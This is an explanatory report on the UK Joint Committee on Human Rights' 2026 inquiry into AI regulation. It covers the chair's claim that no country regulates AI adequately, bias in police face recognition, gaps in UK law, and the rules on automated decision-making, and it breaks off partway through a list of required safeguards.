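# The UK human rights committee's verdict that no country regulates AI adequately

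## The report and where its verdict is stated

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* is a UK parliamentary report on whether the law protects people's rights when companies and public bodies build and use AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), a cross-party group of MPs and members of the House of Lords, published it on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year. The committee found the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked ministers for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

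On the same day the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, went much further, saying that no country's "current legislative and regulatory approach" to AI is "fit for purpose", the UK's included. The sentence appears under the heading "Chair's comment" in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The rest of the notice does not compare different countries' AI laws. In its only international passage, the committee calls for governments to identify risks together and promote consistent standards, and for the UK to keep a leading role at AI summits.

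The report's summary and contents list give little reason to treat the sentence as a finding of the whole committee. The summary is almost entirely about the UK, and its closest thing to a worldwide statement is that governments and human rights protections risk falling behind the technology. The five chapters cover what AI is, the rights at stake, UK law and policy, the problems with existing protections, and the committee's proposals. No heading indicates a survey of other countries. The passage headed "International nature of issue" is about two pages long at most, since it starts on page 56 and the proposals chapter starts on page 58.

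According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land, the members also wrote that the EU's AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for one of the duties they propose. This is a milder judgment than Sobel's, though a law can be a useful starting point and still be inadequate. The claim that no country regulates AI adequately is best credited to Sobel alone, who also has a separate bill on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Press coverage blurred this distinction. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, an opinion piece from the following day, ran Sobel's sentence as its headline next to the words "Britain's lawmakers", and a reader could easily take it for Parliament's view.

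The claim is also broader than the inquiry behind the report, whose stated aim was to investigate how far existing law and regulation protected human rights in the UK. The members did show some interest in other countries. At the first hearing, on 2 July 2025, Lord Alton of Liverpool, who was then chairing the committee, read out draft questions, including how the UK's plans compared with those of jurisdictions such as the EU (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025, a transcript that witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct). In the final call for evidence, the members asked more loosely what lessons the UK could draw from other jurisdictions.

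In answer to the committee, the consultancy Handley Gill wrote that the EU had banned some AI practices, that China had adopted technical standards and rules for particular industries, and that the US Federal Trade Commission was pursuing AI developers on consumer protection grounds. It also warned that the EU's comprehensive approach could hold back innovation and that American opposition might make the EU law unenforceable in practice. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan make submission on Human Rights* (2025) describes how the two international lawyers pointed the committee to an atlas of how 15 jurisdictions use AI in criminal justice. Some members had also been to Strasbourg to talk to the Council of Europe, the 46-country human rights body that drew up a treaty on AI. Material like this is useful for drafting a UK bill, but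 a verdict on every country would require going through the laws one by one, and Sobel named no country except the UK.

Sobel also did not define "fit for purpose". The best clue is in the next two sentences of the comment, which call for protections covering the entire AI supply chain and lifecycle and for a single regulator with the power to enforce them. If that is the test, a country fails when its law covers only some of the companies involved or only some stages of a system's life, even if the law is quite useful. A more lenient test would be whether a country's approach prevents most of the serious harm. Applying that test would require evidence about results, which the press notice does not give for any country outside the UK.

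### What the committee is and what its report can do

A select committee is a small group of members whom Parliament appoints to examine a subject. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) has up to six members from each House and needs at least two from each present to do formal business. At the time of the report, it had six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one crossbencher (a member of the Lords who belongs to no party), so no party had a majority. The committee checks every government bill for compatibility with human rights, according to its *Human Rights (Joint Committee)*, and also chooses broader subjects for inquiries like this one. It does not take up individual complaints.

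The Joint Committee on Human Rights can question witnesses, appoint specialist advisers, report to both Houses and require people to hand over written evidence and documents. It cannot change the law, give orders to a regulator or fine a company. As Rijo points out, nothing changes unless the government accepts the proposals. Even then, Parliament would still have to pass an AI Bill. The committee is entitled to an answer, and it gave the government two months to respond, but the deadline of 14 November 2026 passed with no commitments from ministers, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

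The report has 233 paragraphs and ends with 59 numbered findings, which Rijo counts as 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations. The conclusions are the committee's judgments about the evidence, for example that a type of harm is occurring. The recommendations are what the committee wants the government to do, and they are the part that would shape a bill.

### How the inquiry worked

The inquiry formally opened on 25 July 2025, about three weeks after the first hearing, and the committee took written evidence until 5 September. The law firm Wiggin, in *Inquiry launched into AI and human rights*, noted that social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms were outside its scope. This exclusion matters when reading the verdict because many of the things people commonly complain about in AI reach them through social media feeds.

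The members received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Their special adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham who works across law, ethics and computer science. The first two witnesses were David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology at Queen Mary University of London, and Ravi Naik, a solicitor who specialises in data protection and AI. A later session dealt with who should be liable when an AI system causes harm.

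The Joint Committee on Human Rights' page for its inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, lists ten witnesses for 2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft each sent an executive. Three regulators sent senior people: Ofcom (communications and online safety), the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The others were the head of a small AI company, a consultant, a researcher from the AI safety organisation LawZero, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. None of the ten represented a foreign government or regulator, which is unsurprising for an inquiry into UK law but means that none was there to defend another country's system.

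Lord Alton, not Sobel, chaired the committee during these hearings. He had been chair since December 2024 and presided when Narayan appeared on 25 February 2026, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) shows. Rijo reports that Alton also presided on 9 September, when the committee agreed the text with ten members present. Sobel was a member throughout the inquiry and attended the first hearing, so the comment in the press notice comes from someone who knew the evidence, but it is one member's comment, written to accompany a text the committee had agreed five days earlier.

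The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report more than six months after the last hearing and acknowledged that a lot had happened in between. A new Prime Minister had taken office, and Narayan, who had given evidence as a junior minister, became Minister of State for AI on 20 July 2026, with a place at Cabinet meetings. The committee took Narayan's continued presence in government as a sign that its evidence was still relevant, but conceded that no report could keep pace with the technology and that it might return to the subject. That position seems fair for the UK, where the government had still not produced an AI Bill. It is harder to defend for a claim about the whole world, because the written evidence on foreign law was by then about a year old.

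### Whom human rights law binds

Most of the rights in the report come from the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that the Council of Europe oversees and that is separate from EU law. Three of its articles matter most here. Article 8 protects private life. Article 13 guarantees an effective remedy, meaning a way to have a breach of rights examined and put right. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on most Convention rights in UK courts. It omits Article 13 because the Act itself was meant to supply the remedy. If a court cannot interpret a statute to fit the Convention, a higher court can declare the two incompatible, but the statute stays in force until ministers or Parliament change it.

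The Act binds public authorities, such as police forces, councils, government departments and NHS hospitals. It also binds private firms while they perform a public function, such as running a prison, but it does not bind ordinary companies. This distinction affects legal challenges to live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In September 2025, Handley Gill told the committee about a court challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of it, brought by Shaun Thompson, a member of the public, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had permission to intervene and was arguing that the force's policy was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and free assembly. If a supermarket ran the same software at its doors, a shopper could not bring that claim against it under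 the Act and would have to rely on data protection or equality law instead.

Private companies build most AI, which makes it awkward to regulate through human rights. At the first hearing, Naik asked what human rights even mean against private actors in a field they dominate. Gillie reports in *Parliamentary Inquiry Launched on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* that the committee's terms of reference covered whether human rights standards should apply to the private sector. The Convention does have some indirect reach over private companies. The European Court of Human Rights has held for decades that a state must sometimes protect people from one another as well as from its own officials, and a government can meet that duty by passing laws that bind companies, such as an AI Bill.

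### Developers, deployers and the AI lifecycle

Several companies usually stand between the people who design an AI system and the person it affects, and much of the argument over regulation is about which of them should carry the legal duties. Take a supermarket chain that uses software to sort job applications. One company has trained a large language model on an enormous amount of text. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls this a foundation model: it can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. A second company has used the model to make a program that scores CVs. Both companies are developers, since they design or train an AI model or system. The supermarket is the deployer, because it uses the system on people. (Plenty of AI involves no foundation model. A simple spam filter can learn one task from examples and do nothing else.)

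The AI lifecycle runs from a system's design and training through testing and release to its use and monitoring. Leslie told the committee that people make consequential choices at every stage. One of the earliest is the choice of target variable, the measurable quantity that stands in for what the system's makers want. The firm that makes the CV program can't measure "a good employee" directly, so it has to pick a substitute, perhaps how closely an applicant resembles people the supermarket's managers promoted in the past. If those managers tended to promote men, the program may learn to score men higher. Nobody at the supermarket chose this, and its staff may have no way of discovering it. The applicant sees only a rejection email and may never learn that software scored the application.

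The Human Rights Act gives the applicant no direct claim against any of the three companies, because none is a public authority. If a council bought the same program to fill the same kind of job, the Act would bind the council but not the two companies that built the program. Equality and data protection law could help in either case, but the applicant would first have to find out they had grounds to complain.

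## The committee's case: how AI harms three rights

The committee focuses on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and an effective remedy. A woman rejected by the supermarket's CV program could have a complaint under all three if the program had also used personal information collected without her knowledge.

In its summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights gives two reasons why AI makes such harm more likely or more serious. People often don't know that an AI system is in use or why it produced a given result. The systems also work so fast and are used so widely that a fault can affect a huge number of people before anyone notices. The committee lists four examples: sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline, and face recognition in public places. The summary has no figures for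 any of them. Official testers have published error rates for police face recognition, but the evidence for the other three comes more from what witnesses told the committee.

### Equality and non-discrimination

Article 14 forbids both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, where a rule applies to everyone but harms some group more without good reason. AI is more likely to discriminate indirectly, since few developers would deliberately design a program to mark down Black applicants.

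Discrimination usually comes from the training data, as when the CV program learned from managers who had tended to promote men. Deleting the column that records ethnicity often doesn't help because other columns carry much of the same information. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for ethnicity or poverty.

Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025 that Durham Constabulary had built a tool called HART to estimate whether a suspect would reoffend. The force used the estimate when deciding whether to prosecute someone or offer them a rehabilitation programme. Carlo's organisation found that postcode carried significant weight in the estimate. In principle, two suspects with the same record and alleged offence could have been treated differently because of where they lived. Only an uncorrected transcript of the hearing exists.

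Predictive policing, which uses past crime data to decide whom or where to police, can make racial bias worse over time. If police patrol one area more heavily than another, they record more of its crime, so the software sends them back and they record even more. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the committee that no system trained on data from racist policing would be free of racism until police practice changed and produced new data. On this argument, adding more Black faces or more Black suspects to a dataset fixes only part of the problem.

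The profiling of prisoners could go wrong in the same way. The committee's summary describes profiling that disproportionately affects Black and Minority Ethnic prisoners, but doesn't name the tool. This could mean that the tool rates more Black prisoners as high risk because more of them have long criminal records, while still being equally accurate for everyone, or that it wrongly rates Black prisoners as high risk more often. Researchers could check by taking released prisoners who did not reoffend and comparing what share of each ethnic group the tool had rated as high risk. Even this test would be imperfect, because official statistics count people as reoffending only if they are caught, and police don't watch every neighbourhood equally. Until someone publishes such figures for the tool the committee has in mind, the example is better read as a reported disparity than as a measured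 error. The HART evidence makes the worry more plausible, but it concerns police suspects and was already several years old when Carlo described it.

### The test of police face recognition

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has measured this kind of error in police software for retrospective face recognition. In a retrospective search, an officer submits an image of a suspect from CCTV, a phone or a video doorbell, and the software looks for similar faces among the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds more than 19 million of these photographs, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

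The laboratory's measure was the false positive identification rate. This is the share of searches that return at least one face even though the person the police are looking for is not in the database, so that every face returned is wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives these rates:

| Group | False positive rate | Searches with a wrong result, per 10,000 |
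|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian people | 4% | 400 |
| Black people | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people, but it was much higher for Black women than for Black men. If the figure for Black people is a simple average over all the searches, slightly more than half of the Black test subjects must have been women. Most suspects police seek are men, so the average for Black people would probably be lower in everyday police work. But the rate for Black men was still ten times the rate for white people.

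According to a press report that the AI Incident Database reposted, the figures come from running the tool at a lower threshold for how similar two faces must be before the software returns a match. A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also more of the wrong ones. The Home Office said in the same press report that it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias.

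The result also matters outside the laboratory. Wilding and Boffey found that police forces had successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. In November 2026, almost a year after the NPL's findings became public, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article.

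A wrong face on a list also does not lead automatically to a wrongful arrest. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, an operator checks the software's matches before passing them to an investigator. The inspectors found that this safeguard was weaker in practice than on paper. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. Bot Mutiny reports that in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action. The NPL test is therefore good evidence that the software is biased, but it does not reliably show how many innocent people police have arrested because of it.

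### Privacy and data protection

The committee's own example was live face recognition, which scans people's faces in public without their consent. The main objection is about privacy, and it would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

Article 8 protects private life, but a public authority may interfere with someone's privacy if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and if the interference is proportionate to that aim. Whether scanning a face is lawful therefore depends on the circumstances. In the 2020 Bridges case, the Court of Appeal found one police force's use of facial recognition unlawful. Data protection law adds more detailed duties, including a duty to use personal data fairly.

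AI can threaten privacy through the data people feed into it and through what it works out from that data. Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about Clearview AI, a company that copied people's photographs from social media and sold police forces around the world a service for searching them. Carlo said that the UK's passport and immigration databases had also become face recognition databases, which few people would have expected when they handed over a photograph. Ruiz Diaz pointed out that a language model can sometimes work out where a picture was taken. That could expose somebody who had reported a human rights abuse anonymously, though he acknowledged that it could also help investigators locate the abuse.

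Live face recognition combines the two, since it collects an image of every passer-by and works out who is on the watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST. Carlo estimated from police figures that around 3 million people had their faces scanned in 2025 before the October hearing, and said that fewer than one scan in a thousand led to a positive identification and an arrest. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the police could easily correct its estimate if it were wrong.

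At the same hearing, the Labour MP Afzal Khan asked whether the errors would disappear as the technology improved. Carlo said that 99 of about 100 alerts were wrong in one early deployment at the Notting Hill Carnival, but she accepted that the Metropolitan Police's algorithm had since become a lot better. She objected mainly to the intrusion, which she compared to a police officer at Westminster station taking a fingerprint from every passenger and promising to throw it away afterwards. Most people would find that intrusive even if the officer never misread a print. Pirlot de Corbion added that a camera that identifies people is different from one that only films them, because people may stay away from a protest if they expect the police to know their names.

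How far this supports the committee depends on whether mass face recognition is proportionate, a judgment that error rates alone can't settle. Amnesty holds that the technology is incompatible with human rights however well it works. Someone who thinks that a discarded scan does very little harm to a passer-by, and that finding a violent offender is worth a lot, will disagree. The effect on protests is also hard to measure, and Pirlot de Corbion presented it as a likely reaction rather than something she had counted.

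Officials have also found more ordinary privacy failings. Bot Mutiny reports that the police inspectors found forces holding custody images that they should have deleted, so the database included people who should not have been in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) called on police in August 2026 to improve how they manage face recognition data, according to Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

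Sexualised deepfakes threaten privacy in another way. A private individual uses a tool to turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude or sexual image, then shares it or threatens to. This harm does not depend on whether the tool was trained on biased data, and the state is responsible under the Convention only if it fails to protect her. tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who runs Glitch, a charity that works against technology-enabled discrimination towards Black women, cited Volodina v Russia (2021), in which the European Court of Human Rights treated online abuse of this kind as a breach of Article 8. She also argued that it can amount to degrading treatment, which Article 3 forbids. Sharing such images is already a crime in the UK, but she told the committee that victims still had no quick and affordable way to get redress.

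She cited figures from the advocacy group #MyImageMyChoice: 98% of the deepfakes found online in one year were sexually explicit, 99% depicted women, and new deepfake images had increased by 17,000% between 2019 and 2023. The first two figures are good reason to treat deepfakes as a problem of sex equality as well as privacy. They don't measure how many women in the UK are victims, and a percentage increase that large usually means the starting number was tiny. But the committee hardly needs a precise count, because a sexual image made of a woman without her consent is harmful in every case. With face recognition or prisoner profiling, by contrast, one has to ask whether the system made a mistake and whether its use was justified.

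### The right to an effective remedy

To remedy a breach of their rights, people have to know that something happened to them, find out why, work out who is responsible and be able to afford a challenge. AI can make each of these harder.

Carlo gave the example of a score that helps decide which patients are offered a liver transplant. In her account, which drew on a Financial Times article, no human oversaw the score, patients could not appeal against it and nobody had fully informed them about it. Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a transplant, did research with her family and found that her age stood in her way. Changing other facts about her made no difference to the result. Since the family eventually worked out how the score treated her, the main obstacle was probably that nobody had told her about it, rather than its complexity.

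Some AI systems are hard to explain because they are so complex. Pirlot de Corbion told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that even the people who design or use a system may be unable to explain what it does with data. Such a system is called a "black box". A large model contains an enormous number of learned numerical values, and it is rarely possible to identify a few of them as the reason for a decision. The difference between not disclosing a system and not being able to explain it matters for the committee's argument. A law can fairly easily require a hospital to tell patients about a score, but a law requiring an explanation that nobody knows how to produce would in effect forbid some systems for some uses.

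Workers can face both kinds of opacity. Pirlot de Corbion said that companies in the gig economy use algorithms to rate workers, set their pay and decide whether they get work. At an earlier hearing, David Leslie described to the Joint Committee on Human Rights workplace software that analyses employees' attention to estimate how engaged and enthusiastic they are. Such software could wrongly rate a quiet employee as disengaged, and a manager could then open a disciplinary case in which the employee has to argue against a score without knowing what went into it.

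The committee's claim goes further than this testimony supports, however. The witnesses' accounts are good evidence that employers use AI to flag workers, but the committee refers to AI that flags them "without reasonable cause", which is a claim about errors. Measuring how often the tools are wrong would require checking how many workers in a sample of those flagged had done nothing to deserve it, and the employers hold the records.

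There is better evidence that opacity causes problems in police face recognition. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias in the retrospective search tool only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. If the regulator didn't know, an innocent person whose face came up in a search had little chance of finding out. According to Bot Mutiny, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch has also complained that police do not log their use of these searches, so people could become suspects without ever learning why.

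The solicitor Ravi Naik told the committee that suing a private company to uphold one's rights can cost seven figures, and that companies often refuse to disclose how a system works by calling it a trade secret, even when anyone can download the underlying model. Naik practises in this field, so he was well placed to know, though a solicitor who acts in leading cases will also tend to see the expensive ones.

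### Why scale matters, and how much

Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*, an account of the inquiry's hearings, refers to the technology's "highly scalable harms". The harms are scalable because a faulty program makes the same mistake in every office that uses it, whereas a careless official can mistreat only the people on their own caseload. Carlo told the committee that if police used live face recognition constantly and nationwide, even a small error margin would quickly affect tens of thousands of people.

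This is possible to check roughly. For the number of scans, take Carlo's estimate of 3 million. For the error rate, take a police trial on London's railways, which scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Assume that every force's system is as accurate as the one in the trial, that each scan is equally likely to go wrong, and that the trial scanned exactly 500,000 faces. Then:

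3,000,000 × (1 ÷ 500,000) = 6 false matches

One false match is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Within a 95% margin of uncertainty, the true rate could be more than five times higher, which would mean about 33 false matches. Either number is small for a whole country, though each false match could be serious for the person involved. Carlo said she had watched police at London Bridge hold Shaun Thompson, who is now challenging the Metropolitan Police in court, for about half an hour after he was misidentified.

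If the software were wrong once in every 1,000 scans, 3 million scans would produce 3,000 false matches. On Carlo's figures, the same scans led to fewer than 3,000 arrests, so false matches would outnumber arrests. Even a low error rate can have this effect because very few passers-by are on a watchlist, and the rate applies to everyone else.

So the committee is right that scale can turn a small error rate into a large harm, but it makes an enormous difference which error rate is the true one. At the rate in the rail trial, 10,000 false matches would take 5 billion scans, or about 70 a year for every person in the UK. Constant national scanning could reach that, but it would be a very different country from the one in 2025. Carlo's warning about tens of thousands of people is therefore a forecast, and it depends on far more scanning, worse software or both. (Nobody can do the same sum for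 retrospective searches, of which Infosecurity Magazine puts the number at about 25,000 a month, without knowing how many are for people who aren't in the database and what their ethnicity is.)

Very low error rates also make bias harder to detect. A trial with one false match cannot show whether the software is fair to different ethnic groups. Carlo made a related complaint about an earlier NPL test for the Metropolitan Police, which found no statistically significant discrimination at a certain setting. She thought the trial was very small, and a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a small trial.

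Welfare provides a real example of errors in large numbers. Carlo told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefits reviews. She then said that a significant proportion of the people flagged were flagged wrongly, so it isn't clear whether 200,000 is the number of mistakes or the total number of people flagged. Even if it is the total, the mistakes would be numerous.

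Some of the best-known cases involve no sophisticated AI. Carlo said she would include examples of simpler automated decisions, and one was the A-level grading scandal, in which around 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected. This case supports the committee's point about scale, since a simple formula can harm many people in one day. But it weakens the claim in the committee's summary that the risks are novel. It also suggests that a law covering only advanced AI would miss some of the harm.

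### Human bias and the benefits of AI

People discriminate too, so a biased AI system could still be an improvement on what it replaces. Lord Sewell of Sanderstead, a Conservative member of the committee, put this to the witnesses in October 2025. He said that police already used profiling to look for knife crime suspects, and that accurate face recognition might find the right person more reliably than an officer's instinct.

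Figures from South Wales partly support the worry about instinct. Officers there can photograph someone with a phone and run the picture against police databases. The officer decides whom to photograph, before the software compares any faces. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers selected, compared with about 7% of the area's population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises another Guardian report. They made up 11% of people arrested in the area, so different arrest rates don't explain the whole gap. The numbers are small, at 257 adults and 14 children in the year, and they don't prove that any one choice was unfair.

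If officers pick out too many people from a minority and the software then makes more mistakes about that minority, the two biases add up. Lord Sewell's argument is therefore stronger where software replaces a biased human choice than where it is added to one. Settling the matter would require testing officers and software on the same faces, but the NPL only compared the software's results for different groups.

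Software has one real advantage over an officer's hunch, because a laboratory can run it thousands of times and publish its error rate for Black women. That advantage matters much less if the Home Office does not promptly tell the regulator about the results.

The committee accepts that AI can also benefit human rights. Sobel acknowledged in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice that AI could improve how rights are protected, and gave this as a reason for regulation to focus on the riskiest uses. The most concrete examples came from Naik, who said software could act on people's behalf to request the erasure of their personal data or object to its use, and could make simple legal claims cheaper and faster. He thought AI might strengthen the right to an effective remedy, which the committee fears it will weaken.

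Police use of face recognition can also protect people's rights, including those of victims of violent crime. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which announces new safeguards and an independent watchdog, the Home Office says face recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. That claim covers the technology in general, and live scanning may have quite different benefits from retrospective searches. Liang reports that the London rail trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. Its single false match is reassuring about accuracy, but it is hard to call scanning half a million people proportionate on that basis.

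## The committee's case: where UK law leaves people unprotected

The UK has no general statute on AI. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to put legal requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but Rijo notes that no dedicated bill had appeared more than two years later. Someone harmed by an AI system has to rely on older laws, most of which Parliament wrote for other purposes.

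### The laws that already apply

The Equality Act 2010 bans employers and service providers from discriminating on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability. Unlike the Human Rights Act, it binds ordinary companies. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that the commission also has stronger powers to enforce the Equality Act than the Human Rights Act.

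Data protection law applies whenever an organisation uses personal data. Its main parts are the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The ICO enforces both, and they cover a lot of AI, from training a model on people's photographs to running an app that monitors someone's health.

Some industries also have their own rules, such as those for medical products and online platforms. Public bodies must also comply with the Human Rights Act and the public sector equality duty, which requires them to consider how their policies affect different groups.

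At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". Very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, selling or buying AI. He also said that recruitment, employment and large parts of the public sector, including benefits and tax, have no regulator of their own.

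Existing law still applies in areas without a regulator. The Equality Act, for example, covers job applications whether or not there is a recruitment regulator. But nobody has the job of looking for problems in those areas. Stephenson gave an example from the tax authority, HMRC, which had used AI to look for people still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight.

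Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said at the same hearing that he could not immediately think of anything outside the remit of all three regulators present. He then described chatbots and image generators that do not fall squarely within online safety law. Both statements can be true, because some regulator probably has a reason to look at almost any AI product but may have no power over the particular harm the product causes.

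Police use of AI can be poorly overseen even when many bodies are responsible for it. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 17 December 2025 that policing had almost too many governance bodies. Yet its 43 territorial forces could deploy AI in 43 different ways. They had no central facility for testing AI systems on police data and often relied on sellers' claims about the systems' accuracy.

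### Before a system is released

Developers in the UK usually don't need permission to release an AI system. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, another big industry that can do enormous good and a lot of damage. She asked the three regulators whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. William Malcolm of the ICO said organisations must consult his office about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto "as such".

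The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in its press notice that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. This is slightly too sweeping, because Birtwistle pointed to medicine as a field where a maker must show that a product is safe before anyone uses it. But the claim is true of the CV program in the supermarket example and of most other software that sorts people.

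The medicines comparison also works better for the CV program than for the foundation model underneath it. A tester can give the program matched applications from men and women and compare the scores. The foundation model has thousands of possible uses, and its developer doesn't know most of them at launch. Even the CV program could pass a test at release and become biased later if the vendor adjusts it to the supermarket's own promotion records.

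The ICO does have some influence before release. Data protection law requires companies to build privacy into a product from the start, and Malcolm said his office spends a lot of time with developers at that stage. For five years it has run a "sandbox", a scheme that advises companies on products they are still building. The 2025 data legislation also lets the ICO compel witnesses and order technical reports at a company's expense. These powers could uncover a biased system, but a company can launch without waiting for the ICO to use them. They also apply only where personal data is involved, and Malcolm accepted that questions remained open about foundation models. For example, a developer can't simply delete one person's data from a trained model, so it has to use filters or blocks.

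The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, is in a weaker legal position than any of the regulators. When the committee reported in September 2026, AISI had no statutory power and relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. It could tell a developer about a serious flaw, but it could not demand a model or delay a launch. Free expert testing gives companies a good reason to cooperate, but a company racing a rival to market might decide not to wait for the tests.

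Giving AISI legal powers would do little for someone rejected by a program that screens CVs. Birtwistle said the government had narrowed the institute's scope from safety to security and dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda.

### While a system is in use

Data protection law requires organisations to tell people how they use personal data, and most do this in a privacy notice. Malcolm thought the legal standard was right and that companies needed to do more to meet it. Lefley thought the law itself had a gap. She said people have a right to information about a fully automated decision, but no equivalent right once a human is part of the process. For example, a privacy notice might mention that the supermarket uses software to help assess applications, but the applicant would still not know that nobody read hers because of a low score.

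Louise Hooper, a barrister who advises the Council of Europe on AI, told the December hearing that people's right to know about an algorithm depends on the type of data it uses, and that current data protection law does not cover proxy data. Taken literally, the second claim is too broad, because a postcode attached to a named person is still personal data. Hooper was probably thinking of the stricter rules for "special category" data, which includes ethnicity, health and religion. If a program uses only postcodes, an employer may assume those rules do not apply, even when the postcodes act as a proxy for ethnicity.

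People under police investigation can know even less. Lefley said that the police do not have to disclose a retrospective face recognition search, even to someone they have arrested. The wider government has a public register called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Hooper said that government policy makes it mandatory, but that officials do not use it properly and some algorithms are missing. She wanted Parliament to put it into statute.

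Even someone who knows about the software may not be able to trace the fault. Birtwistle explained that if a large language model tends to discriminate, the bias can spread to every product that other companies build on it. The organisations that deploy those products can't audit the model and may not have the technical knowledge to try. The supermarket could still find a disparity by counting how many men and women the program rejects, but it couldn't tell from those numbers whether the cause was the foundation model, the vendor's changes or its own records.

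AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make this harder. Malcolm said it is often difficult to see where in the supply chain an automated decision was made, or even whether it was made in the UK. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, told the committee that it is possible to make a particular person responsible at each stage, and that buyers can refuse a tool unless the developer meets their conditions. But she said this was not happening.

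Putting a human in charge of automated decisions, the usual answer to worries about them, may achieve very little. If a program ranks 400 job applications, a recruiter with half an hour to spare might read the top 20 and click a button to reject the rest. A human would technically have made the decision, but 380 people would have been rejected without the recruiter looking at their applications.

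The ICO found something similar when it spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that many employers said their tools only supported human decisions, but that the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is nationally, but it does show that the committee's concern isn't hypothetical.

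### Automated decision-making after the 2025 Act

The UK GDPR has special rules for decisions that software makes alone. According to the law firm Wiggin, these rules apply only when the system is making a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and there is no meaningful human involvement.

Before 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR allowed significant decisions about a person to be fully automated only if the person had consented, UK law permitted it, or the decision was necessary for a contract with them, according to Data Protection People's *How the Data (Use and Access) Act Is Changing Data Protection Law*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes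 the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

An organisation can now let software make a significant decision on its own without asking for consent. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the committee that it can rely on its legitimate interests instead, which in practice often means an ordinary business reason that outweighs the effect on the person. In return, it must have measures that do four things:

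- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
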